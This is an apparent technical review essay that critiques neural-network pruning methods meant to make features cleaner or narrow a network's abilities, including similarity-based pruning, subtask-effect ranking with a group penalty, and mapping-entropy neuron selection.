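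Two rounds of pruning reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining feature maps had clearer shapes and were more often symmetrical about the vertical axis. Do and colleagues interpret this as the beginning of reusable, monosemantic features. They show training losses only in plots that compare optimisers and learning rates, so it's unclear how much accuracy the network lost through pruning.

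The cosine threshold is one divided by the number of active neurons in the layer, which is so low that the method hardly depends on similarity. The skull network has 12 layers. If these were hidden layers of 22 neurons each, the network would have 5,478 weights, almost exactly the reported number, and the threshold would be about 0.045, or an angle of 87 degrees. Two neurons that each output 1 on a random half of the pixels and 0 elsewhere have a cosine of about 0.5, so they would count as similar even if they detected unrelated things.

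With such a low threshold, nearly every neuron has a "similar" partner, and each round removes about half of the layer. The weight counts also fit this, since twelve layers of 11 neurons would have 1,408 weights and the skull network had 1,404 after the first round. The method is therefore close to deleting half of each layer at random, except that it gives some protection against losing both neurons in a pair.

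### Was magnitude-based neuron pruning among the alternatives?

Do and colleagues write that other pruning methods didn't produce comparable structure at the same number of parameters. Their appendix lists three: Wanda, LLM-Pruner, and Frankle and Carbin's lottery-ticket method. Wanda and the lottery-ticket method remove single weights, which the lottery-ticket method ranks by magnitude. LLM-Pruner removes whole structures, normally ranked by their estimated effect on the loss. The comparison therefore omits removing whole neurons by the size of their input weights. It also omits removing half of each layer at random, which would be the most useful control given the low threshold.

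To score the networks, Do and colleagues added 0.5 to one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to compare the new picture with the old one. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. All three alternatives scored 0 on every picture, while similarity-based pruning scored at least 0.05 on the skull and 0.07 on the other two. Optimisers that reached a lower training loss gave higher scores.

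These scores are hard to interpret because "yes" has opposite meanings in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, a weight passes if the answer is yes, meaning the picture still shows the same object. In the appendix's prompt, yes means the picture's meaning has clearly changed. Under the main text's definition, a weight with no effect on the picture would pass, so the score would measure robustness more than mixing.

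Do and colleagues also report that features were closer to right angles in the pruned networks. Removing similar neurons would cause some of this by itself, and the measure may also depend on the number of neurons. If it adds up the overlaps of all pairs without correcting for the number of pairs, a cosine of 0.3 between every pair gives an error of 6.4 for 22 neurons but 1.3 for five. Features can also share neurons even when they are at right angles.

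The cleaner structure was also fragile. It disappeared when the skull network had 11 or 13 layers instead of 12, and when a single network had to draw all three pictures.

One of their smaller tests suggests why fewer neurons might sometimes mean less mixing. They trained networks from scratch to combine three stripe patterns, and counted how often the first-layer neurons each responded mainly to one pattern. This happened most often with six neurons per layer and less often in wider layers. Jermyn and colleagues similarly found that the proportion of monosemantic neurons peaked at one neuron per feature. Pruning a layer that has more neurons than it needs could therefore reduce mixing, regardless of how the neurons are chosen, but this test didn't involve pruning.

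### Ranking neurons by their effect on a subtask

*On the creation of narrow AI* describes a pruning rule that depends on what the network is supposed to keep. The researchers measured how much deleting each neuron changed the average loss on one subtask, then removed the neurons with the smallest changes first.

In the artificial task, each input has six control bits and 18 task bits, with three task bits belonging to each control bit. The network must report whether the task bits belonging to the control bits that are on contain an odd or even number of ones. The subtask to keep had the first three control bits on, and the subtask to remove had the last three on. The two subtasks use different task bits, so a network could in principle use separate neurons for them. But deleting some neurons changed the loss on both, which is evidence that those neurons contributed to both subtasks.

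The random seed strongly affected how cleanly pruning separated the two subtasks. The researchers tested five seeds at each of five widths, and pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the wanted subtask by retraining. They don't report how many of the 25 networks permanently lost the unwanted subtask.

This rule can also delete both copies of a duplicated neuron. In the example with neurons A, B and C, deleting either copy removes 0.8x₁ from the output, while deleting C removes 1.6x₂. If both inputs vary equally, the rule correctly deletes a copy first. But the researchers calculated all the scores before removing anything, so the rule would delete the other copy next, and the output would lose x₁ before x₂. Recalculating the scores after each deletion would avoid this.

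Retraining could no longer restore the unwanted subtask if, before pruning, the researchers trained the network on the wanted one with this penalty added to the loss:

λ·Σ√(Σθ²)

The inner sum runs over all the weights of one neuron, including its bias and output weights, and the outer sum runs over the neurons. The researchers set λ to 0.001. Ordinary weight decay shrinks weights more slowly as they get smaller. This penalty shrinks the length of a neuron's weight vector at a constant rate, so neurons that the subtask doesn't need can reach zero. After this training, the researchers could also prune more neurons while keeping the wanted subtask. They describe no control with the same extra training but without the penalty, so some of the forgetting may have come from training on one subtask alone.

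Because the length of a neuron's weight list includes its output weights, the penalty also favours a balance between input and output weights, which makes size a better guide to importance. In another experiment, on recognising even digits, the researchers applied the penalty during pruning and deleted neurons whose weight lists had a length below 0.05. The pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which small networks trained from scratch couldn't do consistently.

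In Llama-3.2-1B, random pruning caught up with pruning by estimated effect only after retraining. With half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions removed, the model pruned by estimated effect was better at first, but after 5,365 steps of retraining its loss was about 1.3, compared with 1.301 for random pruning. The estimated effects had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true effects for residual-stream dimensions, compared with 0.80 for neurons, so the ranking of those dimensions was almost random.

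### Mapping entropy

In September 2026, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, proposed choosing neurons only by their patterns of activity. They recorded whether each neuron's activation was positive or negative, so that every input gave the layer a pattern φ of plus and minus signs. If we keep only some of the neurons, several patterns can become indistinguishable. Mapping entropy measures the information lost:

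S = Σ p(φ)·log(p(φ) / p̄(φ))

Here p(φ) is the true frequency of a pattern, and p̄(φ) is the estimate we get by dividing the frequency of each reduced pattern equally among the full patterns it could stand for. The method keeps the set of neurons that gives the smallest S.

Mele and colleagues tested this on a layer with five copies of each of two neurons. When the copies were exact, the best pair contained one of each, which is what a rule for removing duplicates should choose. But when the copies' input weights had a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the originals, both neurons in the best pair came from the same group, leaving no neuron for the other feature. The method needed four neurons to represent both groups equally.

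In a classifier for the digits 1 and 7 with 30 hidden neurons, the neurons selected by mapping entropy preserved accuracy better than most random sets when 3 to 12 neurons remained. Mele and colleagues deliberately didn't compare their method with selection by weight size, so their results don't show whether mapping entropy is a better criterion than weight size.
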